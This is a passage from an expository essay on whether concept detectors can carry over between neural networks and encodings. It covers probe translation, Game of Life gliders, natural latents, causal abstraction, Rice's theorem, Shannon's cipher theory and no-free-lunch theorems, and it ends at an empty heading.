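Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfect agreement between two models would leave open what either one represents. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent "dog", with the horse case being an error, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". A record of what causes the state fits both descriptions. Similarity scores are computed from such records, so finding the same pattern of activity in a second network would not help decide between them.

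Some philosophers respond that a state's content depends on its function. On this view, a state represents dogs if its role is to help the system respond to dogs, so responding to the horse counts as an error. Early versions of the theory tied function to evolution, which would exclude neural networks, but Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also establish a function. They recommend studying how later parts of a network use a state, as interpretability researchers do when they trace or alter a model's computations.

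The objection applies mainly to the claim that models converge on reality itself, but it also matters for detectors. If a dog probe in one network fires on horses in poor light, an accurate translation will carry this error into the second network, and the agreement between the two probes will look like evidence that both are correct. Structure can also fail to distinguish a concept from its opposite. Contrast-consistent search could divide questions into two groups without showing which group had the answer "yes". An unpaired translator would have the same problem if swapping true and false statements left the shape of the cloud unchanged.

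### Moving a detector from one model to another

Interpretability researchers usually have access to both models, so they can avoid unpaired translation. They can run the same texts through models A and B and fit a matrix M that minimises

Σ |M x_A − x_B|²,

where x_A and x_B are the two activations for a text, after subtracting each model's average. Steering directions and probes then follow different rules. A steering direction v in model A becomes Mv in model B. A probe has to give the same output as before, so its new weights w_B must satisfy w_B·(Mx) = w_A·x for every x. If M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe weights (1, 1) become (0.5, 1). The two rules agree only if M is a rotation or reflection. A feature in a sparse autoencoder involves both, since it has one set of weights for detecting the feature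 and another for rebuilding the activations.

Sparse features may be easier to match than raw activations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* points out that the methods that produce them assume only a few underlying concepts are active at a time. This assumption rules out most rotations. For example, turning (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero entries instead of one. The remaining differences are mainly in order and scale, and researchers can resolve them by checking which features are active on the same texts. Huh and colleagues cite a related 2023 finding about "Rosetta Neurons", individual neurons in different vision models that respond to the same patterns.

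Jha and colleagues tested a simple kind of detector transfer in 2025. They used one model to embed the names of 19 topics, so that each name's vector served as a detector for its topic. Then they translated tweet embeddings from a different model and checked which topic vector was closest. They did the same for medical records with 2,673 descriptions of diseases, where an answer counted as correct if any of the ten closest descriptions applied. For models with different base networks, the results were:

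| Data | Translated embeddings | Untranslated embeddings | Detector and data from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 24–37% | 4–22% | 24–34% |
| Medical records | 9–36% | 3–20% | 76–100% |

On tweets, the detectors worked as well on translated embeddings as in their own model, though they were not very accurate in either case. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, they lost most of their accuracy. Even between models with the same base network, translation made the disease detectors less accurate in all six cases, with a drop from 63% to 37% in the worst. Jha and colleagues call these results comparable, which seems generous. A simpler translator, such as the linear one in the follow-up *mini-vec2vec* (2025), might lose less accuracy.

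Model stitching tests whether a network can use another network's activations, not just whether a detector can read them. A researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter, then measures how well the combination performs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. The networks took in images encoded by different vision models, such as DINOv2 and the caption-trained SigLIP. The paper reports that several stitched combinations could still be used to plan actions with only a limited loss of performance. The adapters were neural networks, which can compute something new as well as change coordinates, so this is weaker evidence of a shared representation than success with a rotation would be.

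Stitching transfers a whole layer of activations, so it doesn't show that adding a single translated direction would change the second model's output in the intended way, as the "say smile" feature did within Claude.

The evidence for probes is more encouraging when the language models are closely related. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes carry over from a base model to one distilled from it, meaning one trained to imitate the base model's outputs. But thresholds can fail to carry over even between datasets, and moving a probe to an unrelated model is likely to make this worse, because distances agree poorly between models. Such a move will therefore probably require some labelled examples run through the new model, if only to reset the threshold.

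## A glider, a flower and a program: patterns whose parts change

Two networks can encode one concept in different numbers, but each network stays the same while a probe reads it. Some patterns replace their own parts as they go. The simplest example is the glider in the Game of Life, a simulation devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A glider (# marks a live cell) develops like this:

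```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

After four steps, the glider's original shape reappears one cell to the right and one cell down. The cells don't move, since the rules only switch them on and off. After eight steps, none of the five original cells is part of the glider.

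### Sixteen templates

The glider has two different shapes at steps 0 and 1, and the same two shapes mirrored across the diagonal at steps 2 and 3. Rotating and mirroring each shape gives eight versions, so gliders heading in the four diagonal directions together take 2 × 8 = 16 forms.

A convolutional layer can find them with sixteen filters. Each filter covers 5 × 5 cells, with a weight of 1 on the glider's five live cells and −1 on the other twenty. If live cells count as 1 and dead cells as 0, the output is 5 when the filter lies over exactly that glider surrounded by dead cells, and at most 4 otherwise. The layer applies the same filters everywhere, so it finds every isolated glider on the grid. Sharing weights across quarter-turns and reflections would reduce the sixteen filters to two.

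The filters fail when something other than a single cell acts as a cell. Enthusiasts have designed large blocks of cells that behave like single cells, switching on and off according to the states of the eight neighbouring blocks. In one well-known design, the OTCA metapixel, each block is 2,048 cells wide. Five blocks switched on in the right arrangement form a giant glider that follows the same rules. The filters may respond to small gliders inside the blocks, but they cannot detect the giant one.

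Someone who knows the design can replace each block with a single live or dead cell and then apply the sixteen filters. The replacement is another example of canonicalisation. But every block design needs its own replacement rule, and nobody can list all the designs in advance, so Ruthenis wants a computer to search for such rules.

### Defining a glider by what it explains

A glider could instead be defined by its effects. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC puzzles, works through this idea in *Finding gliders in the game of life*.

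Suppose some scientists can't see the grid and don't know its rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is live, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider. They are right, since a glider takes 100 steps to travel 25 cells diagonally.

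The scientists then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells live, and runs the rules. ARC looks for an argument for why this model produces so many A–B patterns. If we treat every cell as independent, we predict no connection between the sensors. A better argument has three steps: the five cells of a glider appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell; nothing gets in the glider's way; and the rules carry it through A and then B. The predicted rate of 0.004% is still too low, but it is forty times the rate for coincidences.

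The scientists can also use the argument as a detector. For any new A–B pattern, they check whether the five cells appeared and whether the path was clear. If either check fails, the pattern had some other cause. Building the sixteen filters requires knowing the glider's shape in advance, but this method finds the shape from a correlation. ARC ultimately aims to apply the method to AI systems, so that people can distinguish an observation with its normal cause from one caused by tampering with the sensors.

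Gliders may not be the only cause of A–B patterns. ARC gives the example of an acorn, another small pattern of cells, which is a rarer cause and might set off both sensors as it expands. If gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation, an argument that leaves out acorns still explains almost all of it. ARC therefore accepts a new case as a glider only if every argument that explains nearly all of the correlation in the training data also covers the new case. The argument that leaves out acorns does not cover an acorn, so the detector flags the acorn.

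This strict test also rejects some real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another, but the argument covers only gliders that form by chance at the start. ARC hopes to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of the two sensor readings, which is the passing glider rather than whatever produced it, but it is unsure whether this will work. Every new case also has some feature that was rare in training, and an argument restricted to cases without that feature still explains nearly all of the correlation. The test would therefore reject everything unless ARC can exclude such artificial restrictions.

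The giant glider would probably fail this test too. It takes thousands of steps to cross one block, so it would not produce the 100-step pattern. Sensors that read whole blocks could detect a similar correlation, but explaining that correlation would involve the machinery inside the blocks, which is not part of the argument about small gliders.

### A flower among molecules

A flower has far too many forms to list. In 2020 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, posed the following problem in *Pointing to a Flower*. A simulation tracks every molecule in a garden, and a user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. The task is to write a program that can list the flower's particles at any later time, or draw the flower without its background. The program may return an error once the flower has rotted away. Six simple definitions fail:

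| The flower is … | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the molecules inside the boundary at the start | Most of them are replaced over time |
| whatever is inside the original boundary | The flower moves |
| whatever looks like the original flower | It blooms or wilts, or a similar flower grows nearby |
| an example of a recurring pattern | There may be no other flowers |
| a dense region connected to the original one | Someone puts the flower in a bucket of water |
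| cells with the flower's DNA, and anything very close to them | A microscopy technique swells the flower until its cells burst |

Wentworth's own definition uses information. His boundary extends through time as well as space, so it can follow the flower around. Let X be everything inside the boundary, Y everything far away, and Z the noisy surroundings in between. The noise in Z destroys most details of X before they can affect Y, so Y depends on X only through some summary f(X):

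P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

If the boundary follows the flower, the summary has to include the flower's outer shape, which affects insects and raindrops, but not the arrangement of its cells. If the flower moves and the boundary stays behind, the cells start inside the boundary and end up far away in nearly the same arrangement. Their starting arrangement therefore helps predict something far away, so the summary has to include it. If the outer shape takes 1,000 bits to describe and the cells take a million, the stationary boundary needs a summary about a thousand times as long. Wentworth defines the flower by a boundary whose summary is locally minimal, meaning that any small change to the boundary makes the summary longer.

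This definition handles all the counterexamples in the table. For example, a flower still counts as the same pattern after its molecules are replaced, because their arrangement persists. A petal has its own minimal boundary, so the user must mark the whole flower at the start. The north half of a flower has no minimal boundary, which is consistent with how rarely people treat it as an object.

Wentworth acknowledges that he had not tested the idea in a simulation, and he suggests starting with a wave, which also moves and is made up of different particles over time. He also acknowledges that a boundary tracing every particle that touched the flower might give an even shorter summary, so he adds a penalty for complicated boundaries. One commenter noted that "grammar" and "running" are recurring patterns with no lasting arrangement of parts, and Wentworth's definition doesn't cover them. The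 definition also only follows an object that someone has already marked, so it would not find a second flower or recognise this one in a drawing.

### Objects as what survives a change

*Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* (2023), prompted by *Pointing to a Flower*, is closer to the mathematics of equivariant networks. The post, which its author calls "slightly pruned brainstorming", proposes listing the changes after which a detector should still recognise a flower, such as moving it, viewing it from another angle, letting it bloom or replacing all its molecules. The flower is then whatever these changes leave the same. The motivation comes from physics, where conserved quantities correspond to symmetries and only conserved information survives over long distances.

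The method for building symmetries into a network works for some of these changes. Exchanging identical molecules, for example, is a reordering, and reorderings form a group. Blooming is harder to handle this way, because no simple rule computes the open flower from the bud.

The proposal also has trouble with long chains of changes. If a flower counts as the same after each small step of wilting, it counts as the same after all of them, so the detector must still fire when the flower has become compost. Movement is also a problem. If a flower counts as the same after moving a metre to the left, so does an identical flower already standing there. That is acceptable in a detector for "a flower", but a detector for "this flower" also needs the history that Wentworth's boundary supplies.

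### Natural latents

Two people can make the same predictions about a garden using different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one of them, Alice, can be sure that her concept can be translated into that of the other, Bob. A latent is a variable in someone's model that they do not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas when they observe the motions of its molecules.

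Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both people observe. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

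Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two petals of a flower. Both show the flower's colour, and each has its own random speckles.

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | No, the petals still share a colour | Yes |
| The colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the first petal's speckles | Yes | No, the second petal doesn't show these speckles |

Only the colour meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

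They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use to explain the connection between the two parts. Both petals reveal the colour, and Bob's latent must account for everything the petals share, so it must determine the colour, even if it also contains other details. The converse also holds. Bob can use either petal as his latent, because each satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of each choice only if each petal reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

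The result tolerates small errors. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, then another thousand. On average, seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same outcome.

The guarantee requires that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the world into these parts, and that Bob's latent fully explains the connection between the parts. A natural latent must also exist, and it doesn't always. For example, two coins that match 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. If Alice uses the first coin as her latent, knowing the second still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first.

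For moving a detector between two networks, the theorem shows at best that the second network contains the necessary information. The function that extracts this information may be far too complicated for a linear probe. Wentworth and Lorell note that people still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Do different observers find the same concepts?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is broader than the theorem. It predicts that many different kinds of minds will develop the same concepts because of how the world is structured. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues instead that minds share concepts mainly because the minds are alike. For instance, a system with a black-and-white camera will not develop the concept "blue", and honeybees have a signal for flowers at a certain distance because they collect nectar.

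The essay uses a simple game to isolate the effect of goals. An agent moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and can flip the pixel under the cursor. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores points for a white rim and a black centre. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concept "top half" and the second "rim". An agent with plenty of memory could list what to do at each pixel and would need neither concept.

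In reply, one commenter agrees that agents must share an environment but rejects the other conditions. The commenter argues that senses matter less as abilities grow, since people cannot see radio waves but still came to use the concept. Goals should not matter much either, provided they call for general abilities, and it would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis if highly capable agents with different goals failed to converge. An agent could in principle simulate every particle, but the commenter thinks any correct reasoning that takes little computation uses the natural concepts. Another commenter points out that if the two agents played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves.

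The theorem cannot settle this dispute, because it applies only to two agents that already make the same predictions about the same things. The game is also unusual. If its pixels start out random and independent, no pixel carries information about any other, so the board contains no natural latent except a constant, and concepts can only come from the scoring. In a garden, one petal's colour predicts the next petal's colour, whatever the observer wants. Shared concepts therefore seem more likely for colours and temperatures than for "top half".

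### A two-bit adder

An adder is easier to define than a flower. A two-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 3, each encoded in two bits, and returns their sum in three bits. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of inputs. If the device has no memory, trying all 16 distinguishes an adder from the roughly 280 trillion other functions with the same possible inputs and outputs. The test works whether the device is made of transistors, molecules or falling dominoes.

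The tester does have to know which physical states count as which bits. Suppose an electronic adder uses a high voltage for 1, but the tester thinks a high voltage means 0. To add 1 and 2 (binary 01 and 10), the tester enters high-low and low-high, which the adder treats as 2 and 1. The adder outputs their sum, 3, as low-high-high, which the tester reads as 100, or 4. Under the tester's labels, the device computes a + b + 1 for every pair of inputs a and b.

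*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes an observer's interpretation, such as calling a voltage "1", from the way the device's states cause later states, which is a fact about the device. The mistaken tester changed only the interpretation.

### When the labels do the computing

Almost any device can pass the test if the tester has enough freedom in choosing labels. For example, four plain wires that carry the input bits unchanged have sixteen possible states at their far ends, one for each pair of inputs. If the tester labels the state produced by inputs 1 and 2 "three", the state produced by 3 and 3 "six", and so on, the labelled outputs are correct for all sixteen pairs, but only because the tester did the addition when choosing the labels.

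The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a more general argument of this kind in 1988. He claimed that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states by fixed rules, as David Chalmers explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Suppose an automaton goes through the states P, Q, P, Q while the atoms of a rock pass through four different arrangements. If P means "the first or third arrangement" and Q means "the second or fourth", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. If this were enough to realise the automaton, saying that a brain or a chip carries out a computation would tell us nothing about it.

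*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the usual reply, which is that the mapping must also hold for runs that did not happen. A calculator that has just added 1 and 2 would also have added 2 and 3 correctly. Putnam's labels cover only the rock's actual history, so they don't specify what it would have done in other circumstances.

This reply deals with the rock but not with the wires, because the wires' labels are correct for every input. Chalmers also requires the parts of a computation to match separate parts of the physical system, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The wires fail this test. The last bit of the sum is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs ends in 1, so it depends on two wires. The middle bit depends on all four wires, which leaves no separate part for the last bit.

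### Causal abstraction

The sixteen tests show what a device computes but not how. One adder might add the last bits and carry a 1, while another looks up every sum in a table. Causal abstraction tells them apart by changing the intermediate steps. When the first adder computes 1 + 1, the carry is 1 and the answer is 2. Suppose we overwrite the part that holds the carry with its state from 0 + 0. If the device uses a carry, the answer should become 0.

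More generally, an algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a physical system or network L if

τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i),

where τ translates the states of L into states of H, and ω translates the interventions. This has the same form as the equivariance rule f(gx) = g'f(x). It makes no difference whether one intervenes on the system and then translates, or translates first and then makes the matching intervention on the algorithm.

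Researchers have applied this test to a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier work found no set of units that held the result for one pair, but found that result after rotating a layer's activations.

Allowing a rotation seems harmless, since the numbers in two networks can differ by a rotation anyway. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that each layer preserves all the information in the input and can produce every output, that the possible inputs are countable, and that the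 network has room for the algorithm's variables. The reason is much the same as for the wires. If a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough translation can itself compute the carry or any other variable.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They measured how often an intervention changed the output as the algorithm predicted. For the two-pairs task, a flexible translation reached over 80% on a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. Flexible translations reached 100% even before any training, but linear translations came close only in a fully trained model.

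The flexible translations failed on test sentences containing names they had not been trained on. Their high scores had depended on the particular names, so the scores were not evidence of a general method inside the network.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction reveals nothing about a network without an assumption about how it encodes information. They suggest using linear translations where there is reason to expect linear encoding. In their tests, linear translations worked better as the model's performance improved during training. They find this suggestive but cannot formally explain why it should favour linearity.

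Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a contorted translation, because someone could still use the translation to control the network's behaviour. But they don't think this explains much unless it also predicts new cases. If a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces uses the general algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Researchers can test a claim to have found a concept inside a network in the same way, by fixing the translation on one set of inputs and then trying it on another.

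### Rice's theorem

Most programs accept too many inputs to test them all, so a detector for addition would have to examine the code instead. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. The same is true of any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

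No detector can always tell whether a program adds its two inputs. To see why, suppose a detector D could. For any program P, we can write a new program that accepts two numbers a and b, runs P, ignores the result and returns a + b. The new program adds its inputs if P stops, but never returns anything if P runs for ever, so we could use D to tell whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so D cannot exist.

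Rewriting an addition program without changing what it computes is a symmetry of the concept "addition". A perfect detector of addition must be invariant under all such rewritings, including translations into other programming languages, and must reject every program that computes something else.

Rice's theorem does not apply to the two-bit adder, which has only sixteen possible inputs and always produces an answer. Testing every input soon becomes impractical for larger adders, since two 64-bit numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs. The theorem also allows a detector that sometimes answers "don't know". Unlike no-free-lunch theorems, which concern average performance over all possible problems, Rice's theorem implies only that each detector fails on at least one program. A detector could still recognise addition in nearly all the programs that people write.

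## A message in cipher: what no-free-lunch results rule out

Someone who writes in cipher chooses the encoding so that outsiders will not recognise the message. Ruthenis's list of cases includes a plain message alongside its enciphered version (the ciphertext) and the key. This case is easy for a detector that also has the decryption method, because it can decrypt the text and then look for the concept, which is another use of canonicalisation. If the detector has only the ciphertext, whether it can find the concept depends on the cipher.

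In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon defined a cipher as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key, together with the probability of each key. He assumed that an eavesdropper knows the set and the probabilities but not the key. Similarly, the designer of a rotation-invariant network knows the possible rotations but not which one produced a given image.

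### How many letters determine the key

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, so it has 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) keys. In Shannon's example, the ciphertext XCPPGCFQ has the same orbit as RDHHGDSN and ABCCDBEF. All three have the same pattern of repetitions: the third letter equals the fourth, and the second equals the sixth. The letters carry no other information. Renaming them in order of appearance turns every member of the orbit into ABCCDBEF.

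A short pattern fits many messages. EYE, DAD and POP all have the pattern ABA, so a detector that is invariant under letter substitution must give them the same score. A long pattern usually fits only one English text. Shannon estimated the length at which this happens, called the unicity distance, as

U = H(K) / D.

H(K) is the entropy of the key. If all keys are equally likely, it is the logarithm of their number, which is 88.4 bits for 26! keys. D is the redundancy of the language, the difference between the most information a letter could convey and the amount it does convey. A letter chosen at random from 26 conveys 4.7 bits, but a letter of English text conveys only about 1.5 because the letters around it make it partly predictable. D is therefore 3.2, and Pommerening calculates in *Theoretical Security* that U = 88.4 / 3.2 = 27.6 letters.

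The formula comes from counting wrong keys. There are about 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, of which about 2^(1.5N) are plausible English. If a wrong key turns the ciphertext into something like a random string, the result will look like English with a probability of 2^(−3.2N). The expected number of wrong keys that give plausible English is therefore

2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

This number is about 22 million for 20 letters, 0.4 for 28 letters, and one in a trillion for 40 letters. The count for 20 letters overstates the number of different messages, because a short text doesn't use the whole alphabet, so many keys decrypt it in the same way. Shannon reports that people can usually find several solutions with 20 letters but almost always only one with 30. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective*, derives the same formula by treating the cipher as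 a noisy channel.

The estimate is less accurate for short texts. A shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, has only 26 keys, and the formula gives an estimate of 1.5 letters. Shannon enciphered the beginning of "creases" this way and calculated how likely each of the 26 readings was. The correct reading had a probability of 3% after one letter, 11% after three and 37% after four, when a wrong reading was still more likely. After five letters, only the correct reading remained.

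The formula also applies to data other than letters. An unknown encoding adds uncertainty, and regularities in the data reduce it. If an eavesdropper doesn't know which type of cipher the sender used, Shannon treats the type as part of the key. A thousand equally likely types would add only 10 bits of uncertainty, which about three more letters of ciphertext would resolve. But if a message has no redundancy, because its letters are independent and equally likely, no amount of ciphertext will reveal the key. Shannon suggests that removing the vowels before enciphering would make the unicity distance three or four times as long.

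The eavesdropper also has to know which messages are likely. Shannon remarks that such probabilities would be almost meaningless for a message between Martian invaders. For ordinary messages, he expects errors in the probabilities to matter only if they are extreme.

The unicity distance also helps to judge claims of finding a hidden message. People have claimed to find messages by Francis Bacon in Shakespeare's plays, using complicated rules they devised themselves. With enough freedom in choosing the rules, an analyst can read a message into almost any text, much as the tester's choice of labels made four plain wires appear to add. Shannon advised trusting a solution only if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance of the proposed system.

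### When the answer is unique but out of reach

Even when only one message fits, finding it can take too much work. A machine that tried one substitution key every microsecond would need about 6 trillion years on average. (Shannon's own figure is half that, because he took 26! to be 2 × 10²⁶.) Yet people solve such ciphers by hand, because they can test part of a key without guessing the rest. In a ciphertext of 200 letters, a simple count shows which letters are common and which are rare. Shannon sorts the alphabet into four frequency groups of 2, 9, 9 and 6 letters, which leaves

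2! × 9! × 9! × 6! ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴

keys, about one in two trillion of the original number. If every test could halve the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough.

To prevent this, Shannon recommended making each letter of the ciphertext depend on much of the key in a complicated way, so that an attacker cannot tell when a key is partly correct. Modern ciphers follow this principle. For a 128-bit key, the formula gives a unicity distance of 128 / 3.2 = 40 letters, so a single page of ciphertext almost certainly has only one readable solution. But a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find it. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, and these ciphers are considered secure because many attempts to find one have failed.

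The search can take decades even for a cipher made by hand. The Zodiac Killer sent a 340-symbol cipher in 1969, and David Oranchak, Jarl Van Eycke and Sam Blake solved it in December 2020. In *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, von zur Gathen (2022) puts the unicity distance of this type of cipher between 80 and 152 symbols, which supports their solution. The ciphertext had therefore always contained enough information to determine the message.

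### The one-time pad

A one-time pad shifts every letter by a separate random amount. The key is as long as the message, and the sender never uses it again. If A counts as 0 and Z as 25, adding the key MDU to the message EYE gives QBY. Other keys would have turned other messages into the same ciphertext:

| Message | Key that gives QBY |
|---|---|
| EYE | MDU |
| DOG | NNS |
| CAT | OBF |

Each three-letter message has exactly one such key, and all keys are equally likely. The ciphertext therefore leaves the probability of every message where it was:

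P(message | ciphertext) = P(message).

Shannon called this perfect secrecy and proved that it requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. A longer ciphertext doesn't help, because each letter adds 4.7 bits of key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy. An eye detector that receives QBY can do no better than one that receives only the length of the message.

### If every re-encoding is allowed

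The shifts of a one-time pad can turn any string into any other string of the same length. A detector meant to work in every encoding would have to handle even more re-encodings, since any string might stand for any other, regardless of length. Suppose a detector f is invariant under all one-to-one re-encodings. For any two strings x and y, one of these re-encodings swaps x and y and leaves every other string alone, so f(x) = f(y). Since this holds for every pair, f has the same output for all strings and cannot detect "eye", "truth" or any other concept.

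Smaller groups leave more for a detector to work with. For strings of eight letters, the numbers are:

| Allowed re-encodings | Number of orbits |
|---|---|
| None | 208,827,064,576 |
| Shifting the alphabet | 8,031,810,176 |
| Substituting letters | 4,140 |
| All one-to-one re-encodings | 1 |

Under letter substitution, an invariant detector can still tell 4,140 patterns of repetition apart. For long messages, the pattern is enough for the detector to report what the text is about, because an orbit usually contains only one English text. Under all re-encodings, every text is in the same orbit, so an invariant detector can't tell any of them apart. More computing power or training data wouldn't help, because this follows from the definition of invariance alone. A designer has to leave out some re-encodings, or at least treat some as more likely than others.

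### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

One could give up on a guarantee and hope for a learning method that does well on average, whatever the concept and its encoding. David Wolpert published a theorem in 1996 that rules this out under certain assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out the assumptions, which in the simplest case are:

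1. There are finitely many possible inputs, and each has one of two labels.
2. A learning algorithm is a fixed rule that takes labelled examples and returns a classifier.
3. The error is the share of wrong labels among inputs that were not in the training data.
4. The average runs over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, and each counts equally.

Write A(S) for the classifier that algorithm A produces from the training data S. Then, for every algorithm,

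average error of A(S) on unseen inputs = 1/2.

Averaged over all the labellings that agree with the training data, a classifier is no more accurate on unseen inputs than a coin toss. Exactly half of these labellings give a given unseen input the label 1 and half give it 0, so whatever the classifier answers, it is right for half of them. The theorem also covers noisy labels, but it does not necessarily hold for other ways of measuring error.

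Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate a related result with the example of someone predicting, on each of three mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning from the earlier ones. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. "Expect the same as yesterday" and "expect the opposite" therefore have the same distribution of mistakes across the 8 histories.

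### Two bits

There are four two-bit inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each can have the label 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 labelling functions. Suppose the training data give labels for 00, 01 and 11. Exactly two functions fit these labels, and they disagree about 10. If the three labels are 0, 0 and 1, for instance, the concepts "both bits are on" and "the first bit is on" fit the data equally well.

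If swapping the two bits never changes the label, only 8 of the 16 functions remain, those with f(01) = f(10). The same three examples then determine the fourth label, because 10 must have the same label as 01. This is how weight sharing lets a network recognise a pattern in a place where it never appeared during training.

The assumption helps only if it is true. The table shows what a learner relying on it will answer for 10 after seeing the other three labels.

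| True rule | Label of 01 | Label of 10 | Learner's answer for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits are on | 0 | 0 | 0, right |
| At least one bit is on | 1 | 1 | 1, right |
| Exactly one bit is on | 1 | 1 | 1, right |
| The first bit is on | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong |
| The second bit is on | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong |

If the true rule is "the first bit is on", the fourth example doesn't help either. None of the 8 functions gives 01 and 10 different labels, so the learner cannot represent the rule. The invariant digit detector likewise could not give 6 and 9 different labels.

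The learner labels the input 10 correctly for 8 of the 16 functions and incorrectly for the other 8, as the theorem requires. A learner that always gives 10 the opposite label to 01 is right for exactly the functions where the first learner is wrong.

In a later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert emphasises a formula that applies even when some labellings are likelier than others. It expresses performance as an inner product of two lists that have one entry for each possible labelling. In the two-bit example, it comes to

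chance of being right = Σ P(f) r(f),

where f runs over the 16 functions, P(f) is the probability that f is the true rule, and r(f) is 1 if the learner gets 10 right under that rule and 0 otherwise. If 90% of the rules that occur in practice ignore the order of the bits, the learner is right 90% of the time. If all 16 are equally likely, it is right half the time. The formula makes a learner's success depend on how well its assumptions match the problems it meets.

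### The ugly duckling theorem

A detector that groups together the most similar objects also needs such assumptions. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that similarity itself depends on them. Suppose any set of objects counts as a property, and we measure the similarity of two objects by counting the properties they share. Then every pair of different objects is equally similar, because with n objects there are 2ⁿ sets, and 2ⁿ⁻² of them contain both members of any given pair. This is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count the ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

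A collection holds three pictures: a photograph of a dog, a sketch of the same dog and a sketch of a cat. If every set of these pictures counts as a property its members share, the two pictures of the dog share two properties, one from the set of just those two and one from the set of all three. The two sketches also share two properties, so counting shared properties gives no reason to group the pictures of the dog rather than the sketches. A dog detector has to give some properties more weight than others.

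Any two of the four inputs receive the same label from 8 of the 16 labelling functions, so 01 is as similar to 00 as to 10. Assuming that the order of the bits doesn't matter leaves only 8 functions. All 8 give 01 and 10 the same label, but only 4 give 01 and 00 the same label, so under this assumption 01 is more similar to 10 than to 00. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe Watanabe's theorem as a precursor of the no-free-lunch results.

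### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

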